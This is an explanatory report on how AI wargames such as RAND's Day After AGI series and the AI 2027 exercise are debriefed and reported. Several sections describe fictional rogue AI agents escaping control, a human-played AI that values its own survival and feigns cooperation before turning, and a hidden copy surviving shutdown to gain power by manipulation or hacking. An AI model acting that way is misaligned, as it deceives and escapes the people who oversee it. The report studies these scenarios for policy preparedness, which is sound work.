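# How results of AI wargames are reported to officials, press and the public

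## What an AI wargame produces

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and face the consequences. Armies have used them for two centuries. In the Kriegsspiel of the 1820s, umpires settled each move with tables and dice. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recounts that by the 1870s many umpires preferred their own judgement because the rules were too slow. A tabletop exercise is a wargame played as a guided discussion, usually in a few hours and without detailed rules. The facilitator runs the game, guides the discussion and often decides what the players' moves achieve. A run is one complete playing of a scenario by one group. In this report, an AI wargame is a wargame or tabletop exercise whose crisis comes from advanced artificial intelligence.

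Many of these crises involve loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines the term as an AI acting with substantial autonomy towards objectives that its operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. Under either definition, an AI can be out of control while still running on its owner's servers, so "escape", the word headlines favour, covers only some cases.

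People stage wargames either to teach the players or to answer a question. Panda and Reddie (2026) make this distinction in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, and add that some question-answering games explore a new problem once or twice, while others go through many runs so that analysts can draw inferences for policymakers. The purpose affects what remains after the game. If the aim was teaching, the main product is what the players learned, and the organisers may keep only a thin record of who did what.

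### The exercises that recur

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, runs a series of wargames called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term for AI that could do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. In each game, ten to sixteen players, often playing senior officials who advise the US president on national security, talk through a two-turn crisis in two hours while notetakers write down the discussion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Companion reports cover other scenarios, including *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

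Intelligence Rising grew out of role-play sessions that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. Teams play governments and technology companies racing towards very powerful AI. Each turn, they choose a couple of policy actions, in their own words, and divide up their research effort, and the facilitator works out what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), by three of the game's designers and facilitators and a fourth colleague, reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. It describes Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game that is also useful for exploring possible futures.

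The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs an exercise based on its AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems help build their successors and reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. About a dozen people play roles such as the US president or the AI safety community, and one of them plays the AI. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who has played the AI, says each 30-minute round represents a few months.

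Governments run their own AI wargames. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gathered more than 50 specialists at Microsoft's offices in Virginia for a four-hour simulation of a cyberattack involving an AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The US Army was on its second AI tabletop exercise by April 2026, when it asked technology executives where to invest in automated cyber defences, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis over a state-backed AI model that criminals exploit for cyberattacks. RAND's European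 arm developed these exercises with the British government's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. The G7's finance ministers also plan to hold drills on AI risks, Japan's finance minister said in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

In an AI wargame, language models make the decisions instead of people, though written accounts of the game look similar to those of a human wargame. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two fictional nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear escalation with human players, argue that this kind of game produces data on language models but very little on how people would behave in a crisis.

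### Four kinds of output

All these exercises produce discussion, notes and a story about what happened. The story mixes scripted events, player choices, rulings and opinions.

A scripted event is one the designers wrote into the scenario, so it happens whatever the players do. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack has already killed 26 people in Los Angeles before play begins. The players debate who did it and what to advise. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through digital systems worldwide. Nothing they recommended in the first turn could have prevented this development. The European exercise has a similar scripted event in turn two, when a rival model appears that is as capable as the first. It has few safety constraints and anyone can download it for free, so the officials lose the leverage they had over a single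 developer.

Scripting is useful because every group faces the same problem and a two-hour session reaches the part the organisers want to study. Smith and colleagues write that they emphasised loss of control because people often describe the potential risk as very large, although how it might come about is unclear. A scripted event therefore reflects what the designers thought was worth preparing for.

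Player choices are the decisions people make inside the story, given their role and what they know. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players wanted to strike back at the rogue agents but were unsure how. Wargamers prize this output, and Panda and Reddie value how and why players decide as much as what they decide. The choices also depend on who is playing. Nine of the twelve players in one Robot Insurgency run were junior analysts, while other runs included former senior officials, so the phrase "officials decided" would be much more accurate for some runs than for others.

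After a player makes a move, a ruling determines what follows from it. The ruling can come from the facilitator, the rules or a dice roll, and wargamers call the process adjudication. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules determine the outcome. In free adjudication, the umpire decides, and in semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire may adjust or overrule what the rules produce. Some discussion exercises have no rulings because the next turn comes regardless of what the players choose.

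Epstein's experiment measures how much the choice of referee can affect results. He took 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about a real AI security incident, kept the original dice rolls, and changed only the referee. In one case, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success and the 20-sided die shows 10. Under the rulebook, that claim becomes a target of 9 and the roll gets a bonus of 2, which is the number of listed pros minus the number of cons, adjusted for any effect of the player's resources. The total of 12 beats 9, so the action succeeds. An AI model refereeing freely sets the target at 12 and adds no bonus, so the same action fails on the same roll.

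When Epstein had a model referee the same actions a second time, it reversed 3 to 6 per cent of its own outcomes if it started from the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent if it ruled freely. A panel of four models overturned 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because the changes went in both directions. Two referees can therefore allow the same number of successes and still produce different stories. The referees were AI models and the players followed a script, so the percentages do not carry over to human facilitators, and Epstein did not try to establish which rulings were right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge small differences among themselves as human facilitators, including over how to settle the nationalisation of a company.

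The last kind of output is participants' opinions about the real world after playing the game. For example, RAND's players said that the United States needs a faster way to trace an AI-enabled attack to its source. Many such opinions come out in the debrief, the discussion right after play. In a tabletop exercise, opinions are hard to tell from choices. When a player cast as a cabinet secretary asks for backup communications, a notetaker has to guess whether the player is making a move in the game or commenting on the government's real communications.

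### Three ways for an AI to escape

Suppose a journalist hears that in a wargame "the AI escaped". What the journalist can fairly write depends on where the escape came from.

In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents' escape was part of the script. It would be fair to report that RAND asked current and former officials and analysts how they would respond if AI agents spread out of control. "AI escapes in RAND simulation" describes the plot accurately but is misleading as news, because it presents the premise as a result. The agents escaped in all four runs, but that isn't a finding either, because the script guaranteed it. The players' responses can be reported as results, but it would be wrong to write that the players failed to prevent the escape, since the game never gave them the chance.

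In the AI 2027 exercise, a person plays the AI. When Adler played it, he began by rolling dice for its values. The roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity, and he had to work out what such a system would do. If the AI escapes the developer's control in a game like this, a reporter may write that a person playing an AI, under instructions to value its own survival above humanity's good, chose to escape and that the other players did not stop it. Readers learn from this what a knowledgeable person thinks a badly motivated AI might try. The same paragraph of the news story should also say that the motive came from a dice roll and that the designers set how fast the AI grew more capable. Adler also concedes that his plans were probably worse than any a real superintelligence would devise, so a human player is a poor guide to the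 limits of such a system.

An AI's escape can also be the facilitator's decision. When a team in Intelligence Rising builds a very advanced system, the facilitator determines how safe it is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this among the points that different facilitators have handled differently. A report of such an escape needs to say that the players released the system and the facilitator judged their precautions too weak to hold it. When dice decide the outcome, the report needs to include the odds. If a game's designers require a 12 or better on a 20-sided die to contain the AI, it will escape in 11 of 20 runs on average. The statement "the AI escaped in more than half of the games" would then reflect the designers' choice of 12.

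If no AI escaped during the game but several participants said over coffee that they expect a real one to escape one day, the story is about their expectations. How much weight those expectations deserve depends on the participants' expertise, and the game adds only the fact that they spent an afternoon thinking about the subject.

AI-played games complicate attribution further, because a language model may be both player and referee. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that the model's text then determines both what an actor attempts and what happens in the simulation. Before writing that "the AI chose to escalate" in such a game, a reporter would have to find out whether a model made the choice, ruled on its success, or did both.

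### Who receives the results

The players get the results first and most fully, and many want practice or contacts from the game. After the CISA exercise, an agency official told Axios that it had helped both sides learn whom to call when an AI incident happens. An account of the game's plot would not show that benefit.

Sponsors, who commission or pay for a game, want help with a decision. The Army, for example, wanted to know where to put its money. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), written by a practitioner, finds that the question a sponsor asks at the first meeting is usually not the one that matters, which comes out later. Companies can also sponsor their own games. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed in October 2026 that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises.

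Officials who were not in the room need something they can put into a plan. CISA planned to use its lessons in a playbook for AI security incidents. The officials in the European sessions asked for thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. These are opinions in the sense used above, and they are often the most valuable output for this audience, because an official can set a missing threshold without believing that the scenario will happen.

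Journalists look for an event involving people, and the most vivid one in a wargame is the scripted crisis. When CISA did not disclose its scenario, Axios wrote about who attended, how long the exercise took and what the participants thought of it. When the subject of a scenario becomes public, it tends to be the headline, as in Wilkins's *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (2026), a follow-up to an Axios report. OpenAI's comment that such scenarios are "not treated as inevitable" appears several paragraphs down.

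Members of the public mostly learn about AI wargames through stories like that one, and many are already worried. Wilkins cites a Politico survey in which about two-thirds of Americans had at least moderate anxieties about AI destroying humanity. These readers want to know how likely the crisis is and whether anyone is ready for it. Robot Insurgency provides some information about readiness through the players' choices and the gaps they complained of. It doesn't estimate how likely the attack is, because Smith and colleagues built the scenario to find out what a government would need.

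## How the debrief turns play into findings

The debrief, which exercise staff also call a hot wash, is usually the last time everyone who made a decision is in one room. An organiser who wants to know why a player did not act on a warning therefore has to ask then.

Prussian officers stressed the debrief in Kriegsspiel. *The post-mortem* (2022), a set of notes on running such games, ranks the discussion as by far the most important element when the purpose is education. The discussion can also be awkward, because one side has usually just lost and has an interest in blaming the dice. In an AI wargame, the human teams may all lose together, and they can then blame whoever wrote the scenario.

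### Agreeing on what happened

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US federal manual for emergency exercises, provides for two meetings when play ends. In one, an experienced facilitator leads the players through what went well and what needs improvement, and the players clarify points for the organisers and fill in feedback forms. In the other, the facilitators and evaluators compare what each of them saw. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) allows for reviews during play as well as after it.

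The debrief works well only after the players have left their roles. The British handbook describes a 2008 game about negotiations over Palestinian refugees, run by the London think tank Chatham House, in which the team playing the Palestinians asked to phone Ramallah for instructions from the real leadership. Players that committed may keep arguing their role's case after the game ends, so the facilitator has to announce the end of play and ask people to speak for themselves. RAND asks its players for only light role-play, which makes the role easier to leave. But light role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a former Treasury official is speaking as the fictional secretary or from experience.

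The group then goes back over events. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a US health agency's advice for medical teams, has the leader recap the situation and key events during the discussion. The Homeland Security manual calls the full version event reconstruction, and evaluators do most of it later from their notes. They combine several sources into one factual account of who did what, when, where and how. They deliberately leave out why, which lets people settle the sequence before anyone starts defending a decision.

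The players also need to hear which events were scripted, which were another player's choice and which came from a ruling, because they often can't tell during play. Facilitators sometimes soften an extreme result to keep a game on course. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that this can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. Facilitators who do this should tell the players in the debrief.

### Hidden moves

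When teams sit in separate rooms, each knows only part of what happened. Red Horizon, a crisis exercise for senior leaders in government, the military and industry, divides up to 70 people into teams for the United States, China, Russia and NATO. *Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center, describes what happened to the American team in 2018.

During a quiet stretch of the negotiations, the team's monitoring system crashed. When an analyst restarted the central computer, the screen showed the paths of every American long-range nuclear missile to targets in Russia and China, and a countdown with less than a minute left. The crash had caused the AI software to take over the American side, with the goal of winning. Nobody could recall a missile after launch, so a specialist cancelled the weapons by hand, one system after another. One participant remembers that about five seconds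 were left. The other three teams learned of the incident only in the final debrief.

Without that discussion, most of the participants would have gone home describing an afternoon of diplomacy. During the panic, the Americans had also asked whether the Russians and Chinese could see the launch preparations, and the debrief could establish that they had not seen them. The debrief can also ask how the Russian team would have reacted if it had seen them, but the answers are opinions about something that did not happen in the game.

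The Davis Center essay presents the episode as a grave lesson in the dangers of AI, but by its own account the trouble began with a software crash, after which a program built to play one side of a simulation began to do so. That looks like a fault in the exercise's computers. We can learn very little from it about whether an AI could take over the real American arsenal, which depends on how the real command system works. The team's behaviour in that minute is better evidence. The players had no agreed way to tell Moscow and Beijing that the launch was an error, and they ended up relying on one person with a mouse. A careful debrief would report the signalling problem as a finding, but not the launch itself.

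### Why the players did it

Once the group agrees on the facts, the players explain their choices. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* has evaluators ask what happened, what should have happened under current plans, and what effect the difference had. They then keep asking why until they reach the root cause. Suppose a team failed to warn other governments about a rogue AI. The players say they didn't know whom to call. Asked why, they say that no agreement names a contact. Not knowing whom to call sounds like one team's mistake, but without a named contact, other players would have had the same problem.

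This method assumes that a plan exists to compare the play with. There may be no plan for a loss of control, and in Robot Insurgency the players said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. The debrief then produces a useful list of missing plans, but nobody can score the players against it.

The person who plays the AI often has the most to explain. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler (2025) describes playing that role. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team ran the session, and the other players used their knowledge of AI or national security to pursue their characters' goals.

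The other players in such a game can see what the AI does but not why. Adler's AI was assigned its motive by a dice roll, and it valued its own survival above humanity's good. An AI like that might cooperate for several rounds because cooperation is the safest course, and to the other players it would look the same as a well-meaning AI. Only the person playing the AI can tell the group which kind it was and when, if ever, it planned to turn on them. Adler valued the role because it gave a view of what trying to succeed as a misaligned AI is like.

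But people tidy up their reasons once they know how the game ended, and a player who improvised may sincerely remember having a plan. British defence analysts partly address this in the large games that test the structure of the armed forces by having players write down their insights after each turn, before they know what happens next. An AI player could do the same, and the group could then compare the notes from round two with the explanation given at the end.

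### How one group decided it had lost

Another run of the AI 2027 exercise, held in Washington, included well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. One participant wrote that the players lost despite getting the clearest warning they could have hoped for. The AI went rogue in plain sight, and they responded by shutting it down internationally and unplugging all the servers.

The shutdown had taken a few months of game time, and by then a very capable copy of the AI was hiding on a few computers. When the game stopped there and the players assessed their position, they largely agreed that the copy would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to build up its power, perhaps by manipulating people, by hacking or by a method nobody in the room would think of.

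In the game, the copy survived, but no player or facilitator had the AI take over anything after the shutdown. The group concluded afterwards that they had lost, and qualified that judgement with "largely" and "probably". "We lost" leaves out both words, and a reader who sees only that version would reasonably picture a final turn in which the AI wins.

The UK Ministry of Defence lists consensual adjudication, in which players and adjudicators decide an outcome by collective opinion, among its wargaming methods. The group's decision at the end of this game could be read as a ruling of that kind, but the result still depends on what the participants believed about superintelligence. Many of them probably held a view on that before the game, and the game can't show that the view is right.

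The conversation was still useful because the participant came away with a specific observation, that the players had switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. Another group could try a different choice. People can also investigate some related questions without a game, such as how much hardware such a model needs to keep running and whether it could obtain more without anyone noticing.

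### Sorting the game from the world

The Washington case shows why a debrief needs a separate step in which the group asks which results the game itself caused. James Moorhouse, who writes Turn Zero, says the discussion after a game is usually about whether it taught something about the problem or only showed what one team did on one day. A third possibility is that something odd in the rules produced the result. One player of the AI 2027 exercise complained of this. The player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, but the facilitator had time only for quick, improvised calls. When a strategy fails in a game like that, the group should ask whether the strategy was bad or the facilitator's call was rushed.

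Tickner's *The DEWH Lessons Process* distinguishes findings from lessons at Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub. It defines a finding as a conclusion that a wargame has identified, whereas a lesson means that something must change, such as a policy, a budget or the way an organisation trains its staff. Before anyone treats a finding as a lesson, the hub's staff compare it with evidence from real operations, training and history, and from what allies and adversaries have done.

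In AI wargames, the comparison helps with some findings much more than others. If players complain that they couldn't reach the right people at an AI company, staff can look at how governments and companies communicated during past cyberattacks. But there has never been a superintelligence, so staff have no record against which to check the claim that a hidden copy would win. Until there is technical evidence, the game shows at most that a group of informed people found that outcome plausible. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says that wargames in general are good at showing that something is plausible, as opposed to probable.

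The Homeland Security manual assigns a notetaker to record the debrief, which leaves the facilitator free to ask follow-up questions. Analysts later use the notes to write the after-action report. The manual also calls for evaluators to observe under non-attribution, a promise that people may report what someone said but not who said it. The promise makes officials more willing to admit a mistake, but it also makes the result harder to judge later, since a remark about nuclear command carries more weight from a former commander than from a junior analyst.

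### RAND's second look

RAND fits its debrief into the two-hour exercise. At the end of turn two, according to Smith and colleagues, the facilitator asks the players to evaluate their initial responses. In turn one of Robot Insurgency, the players want an assertive response if China is behind the cyberattack, to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. Once they learn that AI agents are responsible, they want China's rapid cooperation in locking down networks. The players judge the two courses to be incompatible, which makes evaluating their initial responses uncomfortable.

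When players look back after both turns, they can pick out measures that would have made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and hardening the defences of critical infrastructure. A single round of advice would hide these measures, which RAND's players called no-regret options. They are among the exercise's more reliable findings because they don't depend on the culprit written into the scenario.

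Hindsight distorts the exercise. Once players know that an AI was behind the attack, the early clues look plainer than they were and the option of confronting China looks more foolish. Comparing the retrospective answers with the notes from turn one shows how far players' views moved, but not how they would have coped with a real crisis that stayed ambiguous for months.

In some runs the facilitator also asks the group to work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it, which RAND calls backcasting. In two exercises, players considered building shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines, an idea that had seemed like an obvious fix during the emergency. When they had to imagine introducing the switches in peacetime, they raised concerns about security, civil rights, and whether the government could work with so many manufacturers.

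Backcasting yields suggestions that nobody has tried, even inside the game. RAND has proposed a way to test one. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, some players may start with the ability to trace the attack quickly, which earlier players had wished for. If those groups still argue about whom to blame, the earlier players misjudged what would help. This would still be evidence about players in a scenario, but it is better than counting how many players asked for that ability.

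### What debriefing measurably improves

Researchers have measured the effects of debriefing, mostly in medicine, the military and laboratory teams. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), pooled 46 samples with a total size of 2,136. People and teams that debriefed did 0.67 standard deviations better than those in the comparison conditions, or 0.54 when three unusually large results are excluded. Keiser and Arthur, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), pooled 61 studies and found an overall effect of 0.79.

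Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also express their result as an improvement of about 25 per cent. This figure matches a change in rank, though it is easy to misread as scores rising by a quarter. If scores follow a bell curve, a debrief would move a performer from the exact middle of the comparison group to above about 75 per cent of it. That is a large gain from debriefs that lasted 18 minutes on average.

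The gain was in performance, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli left out studies of other outcomes such as attitudes. The studies measured performance using sources such as game scores, simulator reports, hospital records, and ratings by experts or by the participants themselves. Studies that relied on ratings showed an effect of 1.07, against 0.58 for those with objective measures, so people probably overestimated the improvement. Many of the studies also lacked random assignment, which leaves some doubt about how much of the gain the debriefs caused.

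None of these measures assess whether a group's conclusions about the world were true. A surgical team can discuss a simulated emergency, then repeat it the next week and get a new score. Players who discuss a loss of control can also repeat the game and may well do better, but part of what they have learned will be how this scenario works and which arguments its facilitator finds persuasive. The research therefore supports debriefing as a way to teach officials, but it is not grounds for believing an exercise's findings about AI.

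### How debriefs go wrong

Differences in rank can keep players from speaking. Moorhouse describes the player who goes quiet because the boss is in the next seat, and points out that a transcript would show the silence but not the reason for it. Some AI wargames deliberately seat former deputy secretaries beside junior analysts, which creates this risk. The standard remedy is a feedback form, because everyone can fill one in without being overheard. The Homeland Security manual notes that written answers vary in quality and leave little room for follow-up, and it lists individual interviews as a way to go deeper. Interviews take time to arrange, and busy officials may be hard to reach after they leave.

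A facilitator can lead the group to a conclusion without meaning to. Facilitated debriefs in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had three times the effect of unfacilitated ones, although only two samples lacked a facilitator, and the researchers had in mind someone impartial as well as knowledgeable. Impartiality is harder to achieve in AI wargames, because the person who knows the scenario best often works for the organisation that wrote it, as in Adler's session. If that person opens by asking how the government could have stopped the AI, the discussion starts from the premise that the danger was real and that the government was the one to stop it. Asking what surprised people leaves more room for other views. The notetaker's headings also influence what the debrief covers. RAND's notetakers listen for key issues and for capabilities and playbooks the government might need, so there is no obvious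 heading for a player's view that the whole crisis is far-fetched. Having the evaluators compare notes in their own meeting provides some check, unless they all helped to design the game.

The most common problem is a lack of time. One player said an AI 2027 session took over six hours, and by the end of a day that long people are tired or have to leave. *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a set of teaching slides, lists ending a game with no debrief or report as a common failure and advises scheduling the analysis from the start. Keeping to that schedule is hard because the time usually goes to something worthwhile. Moorhouse, for example, would let a good exchange between players continue even when it takes time planned for something else. In the pooled research, longer debriefs did not have reliably larger effects, but only 17 samples reported a length, and their teams averaged about five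 people, who need less time than sixteen officials with different secrets to reveal.

Organisers can also hold a second discussion later. Immersive's *Debrief Facilitation Tips*, a guide from a company that sells cyber exercises, distinguishes a hot debrief, held immediately, from a cold debrief, held a few days later when people have had time to reflect. The British Foreign Office held a one-day follow-up a few months after the 2008 refugee game. For Intelligence Rising, an outside expert asked three senior facilitators structured questions about lessons from their games. A delay helps people see patterns across sessions, but they also forget the dull parts, so the quality of a late discussion depends on the notes they bring.

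Dull parts of a game also tend to get neglected in a hot debrief. After a nuclear countdown, few people want to discuss the previous three hours of negotiation, even if those hours held more that a diplomat could use. Under the Homeland Security manual, evaluators receive a guide before play starts that lists the tasks to watch for, so they have something to report on each task whether or not it was exciting. The guide can't anticipate everything. Moorhouse gives the example of someone on the opposing side proposing a move that the room dismisses with "that would never happen". He thinks such moments are often among the most useful of the day, but they reach the report only if someone writes them down and makes sure they are included.

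## How the after-action report is written

An after-action report is a written account of an exercise and its findings, usually with recommendations. Most people who hear about a wargame did not attend it, so they depend on this report or on someone's summary of it. The people who write it have to cut hours of discussion down to a few pages, and so they decide what counts as a finding.

The Robot Insurgency report, which Smith and colleagues published in October 2025, is a good one to examine closely because it covers only four runs with 50 players. It summarises them in 15 pages.

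### From notes to findings

Before anyone played, RAND chose three headings for its notetakers: key issues, capabilities the players wished they had, and playbooks, which are plans written in advance. Afterwards, RAND analysts who had watched the runs went through the notes and picked out the judgements that the players' decisions seemed to depend on. They identified seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

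Fixed headings make the runs easier to compare and the report easier for a busy official to scan. They also leave much to the analysts' judgment, because RAND's notetakers record both what players ask for and what the discussion implies they would need. In every run of Robot Insurgency, players questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, drones and other connected machines, and they wanted to know how to shut down only the riskiest. The analysts inferred that the government needs to know which machines are in use, needs a way to work with the companies behind them, and may need shutdown switches in the machines. The text often marks such inferences with the word "implied", but the headings, which many people will read first, don't mark them.

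The organisers' own ideas can also end up in the findings. Players discuss courses of action presented by their fictional staffs, and in turn one the scenario's government is already considering both military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems. Players in all four runs then wanted to shut systems down. Smith and colleagues do not reproduce the options in full, so readers can't tell whether players would have thought of this unprompted.

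### Whom the players blamed

The main finding is a dilemma that came up in RAND's debrief: players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. They considered China, a rogue AI and terrorists. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that would ideally include China. They therefore asked for faster attribution, which means tracing an attack to its source.

Smith and colleagues write that attribution "emerged" as a key need, which slightly overstates the result, because RAND hid the attacker's identity in turn one and invited the players to discuss who was responsible. Every group was therefore bound to talk about it. A more informative result is that players found that the best responses to different suspects were incompatible. Players in all four runs, whose backgrounds differed greatly, went on to suggest investing in faster attribution.

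Players in every run also worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. If a rogue AI were responsible, forceful action against China could alienate the partner they needed most. It is clear without a game that a government should respond differently to a state than to a rogue AI. The runs add some evidence that people in the role feel pulled towards acting forcefully before they know which one attacked them.

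Other findings depend heavily on the script. For example, players wanted a psychological analysis of the rogue AI, to learn what it was after and how to talk to it. In RAND's script, the AI never communicates and has no known motive. If it had been talkative, players would probably have asked for something else, perhaps ways to tell whether it was lying.

### Who the 50 players were

The table below lists the players in each run as Smith and colleagues give them, with totals added.

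| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials. Eleven of them were in run 4, where everyone had worked in government, and the other three runs had 6 officials among 39 players. An average of about four officials per run would be correct but wouldn't describe any of the four groups. By comparison, Shamir and colleagues put 15 to 20 senior officials in each of their European sessions.

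The prose makes the players sound more senior than the table does. Smith and colleagues write that two of the four groups included current or former senior principals in roles they knew directly, and that two contained a mix of former principals, RAND analysts and people from other research organisations. Most readers would take this to mean that all four groups had at least one principal, but the table shows principals in every run except run 3. Both accounts can be right if one group fits both descriptions, for instance if runs 2 and 4 had the experienced principals and runs 1 and 2 were the mixed groups. But then the prose leaves out run 3, which had nine junior analysts. This doesn't change any of the findings, but anyone who quotes the passage without the table will overstate how senior the players were.

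The table also combines current and former officials, so readers can't tell how many of the 17 were serving at the time. It doesn't separate RAND's analysts from outside ones, so up to 33 players could have been colleagues of the people running the game. Smith and colleagues don't define "principal", and they mention former deputy secretaries among the players, although deputy secretaries normally attend the committee one level below the one in the game.

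RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people from agencies that AGI might affect, then people whom invitees and RAND's own experts recommended. It deliberately mixed technical and non-technical policymakers. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but it favours people who already take AI seriously. A real cabinet might include a few who don't, and they could slow the discussion or raise useful questions that these players missed.

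Players' existing beliefs can decide what they recommend. In the six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Players who stressed safety leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of America's lead. If RAND had invited more people from either group, the balance of recommendations would have shifted, even with the same scenario.

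### What "many participants" can mean

Smith and colleagues summarise opinion with phrases such as "many participants", without giving numbers. In a pool of 50, "many" might mean 20 analysts and no officials, or all 11 people in run 4, which would be very different findings. For example, players said the United States had not done the thinking needed for a response plan. A serving official might know whether a plan exists, even a secret one, while a think tank analyst might know only that nobody has published one.

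The body of the report is more precise because it often gives the number of runs in which something came up. Players in all four runs wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. The public's reaction came up in two runs. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

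The summary of an after-action report can make a point seem more widely shared than the body does. In the body, players in one run point out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks. In the key takeaways at the front, "many participants" indicate that the country would need secure communications and backup systems. The phrase fits the backup systems, which players in every run discussed. But if secure communications came up in only one run, at most 14 people raised them, and an official who reads only the takeaways would have no reason to suspect this.

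Secure communications may still be a good idea, even though only one person raised it. If that person had run a government network, the remark could deserve more weight than a wish all four groups shared. Readers need to know what relevant expertise the players had, as well as how many of them held a view.

### Changes between runs and runs nobody reported

RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues disclose this in a footnote but don't list the changes. Improving a game as you go is reasonable when the aim is to collect ideas, but it makes differences between groups harder to explain. If the run numbers follow the order of play, the all-official group played the most revised version, so anything unusual about its discussion could come from who the players were, the revisions, or chance.

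Smith and colleagues at RAND put off any analysis of trends, and any judgement about which policies are best, until they have enough runs of a scenario. This restraint is welcome, partly because four runs are too few to show how often a group would choose a particular response.

The published reports also cover only a small share of the runs. In October 2025 Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and over 1,400 player hours. The Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots reports of that month together cover ten runs. RAND's web page for the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*, now refers to hundreds. Reports take time to write, so the gap isn't suspicious, but readers need to know the total. If organisers publish only the scenarios that produced lively discussions, players will look more worried, or more inventive, than they usually are.

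RAND discloses who reviewed and paid for the report. Smith and coauthors thank two colleagues, Mike Decker and Emily Yoder, for peer reviews. A reviewer can spot a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence in the report, but to check whether the notes captured the discussion, someone would have to compare them with a recording, a second set of notes or a player's memory. The report doesn't mention anyone doing this.

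RAND started the project itself and paid for it from its own income and from gifts. It names eight donors, including the investor Jaan Tallinn and the foundation Open Philanthropy, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Even if that is true, money from people who worry about AI risk makes games about it more likely to be run. The funding may help explain why RAND chose this subject, but readers can better judge whether a finding is sound from the notes and the method.

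### A larger set of runs

RAND's report on Viral Uplift, by Shenk and colleagues, appeared in April 2026 and draws on ten runs with 119 participants. In this scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI helped to create, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players debated whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or only makes existing ones worse. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

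With ten groups rather than four, it is easier to tell whether a view was peculiar to one group. Participants also identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the highest-priority capability, so the report gives more than an unranked list of what they wanted. The strength of this evidence depends on how RAND produced the ranking. A vote by 119 people would be better evidence of what they wanted than analysts' impressions of which topic came up most.

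The scenario probably helped surveillance rank first, because players already facing a pandemic would obviously want to detect the next outbreak. If they had encountered the AI model a year before the accident, they might have ranked controls on the model higher. All ten groups faced the same pandemic, so more runs of that scenario can't correct for this. RAND plans to compare results across scenarios, which would help more.

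### A report from the facilitators' memories

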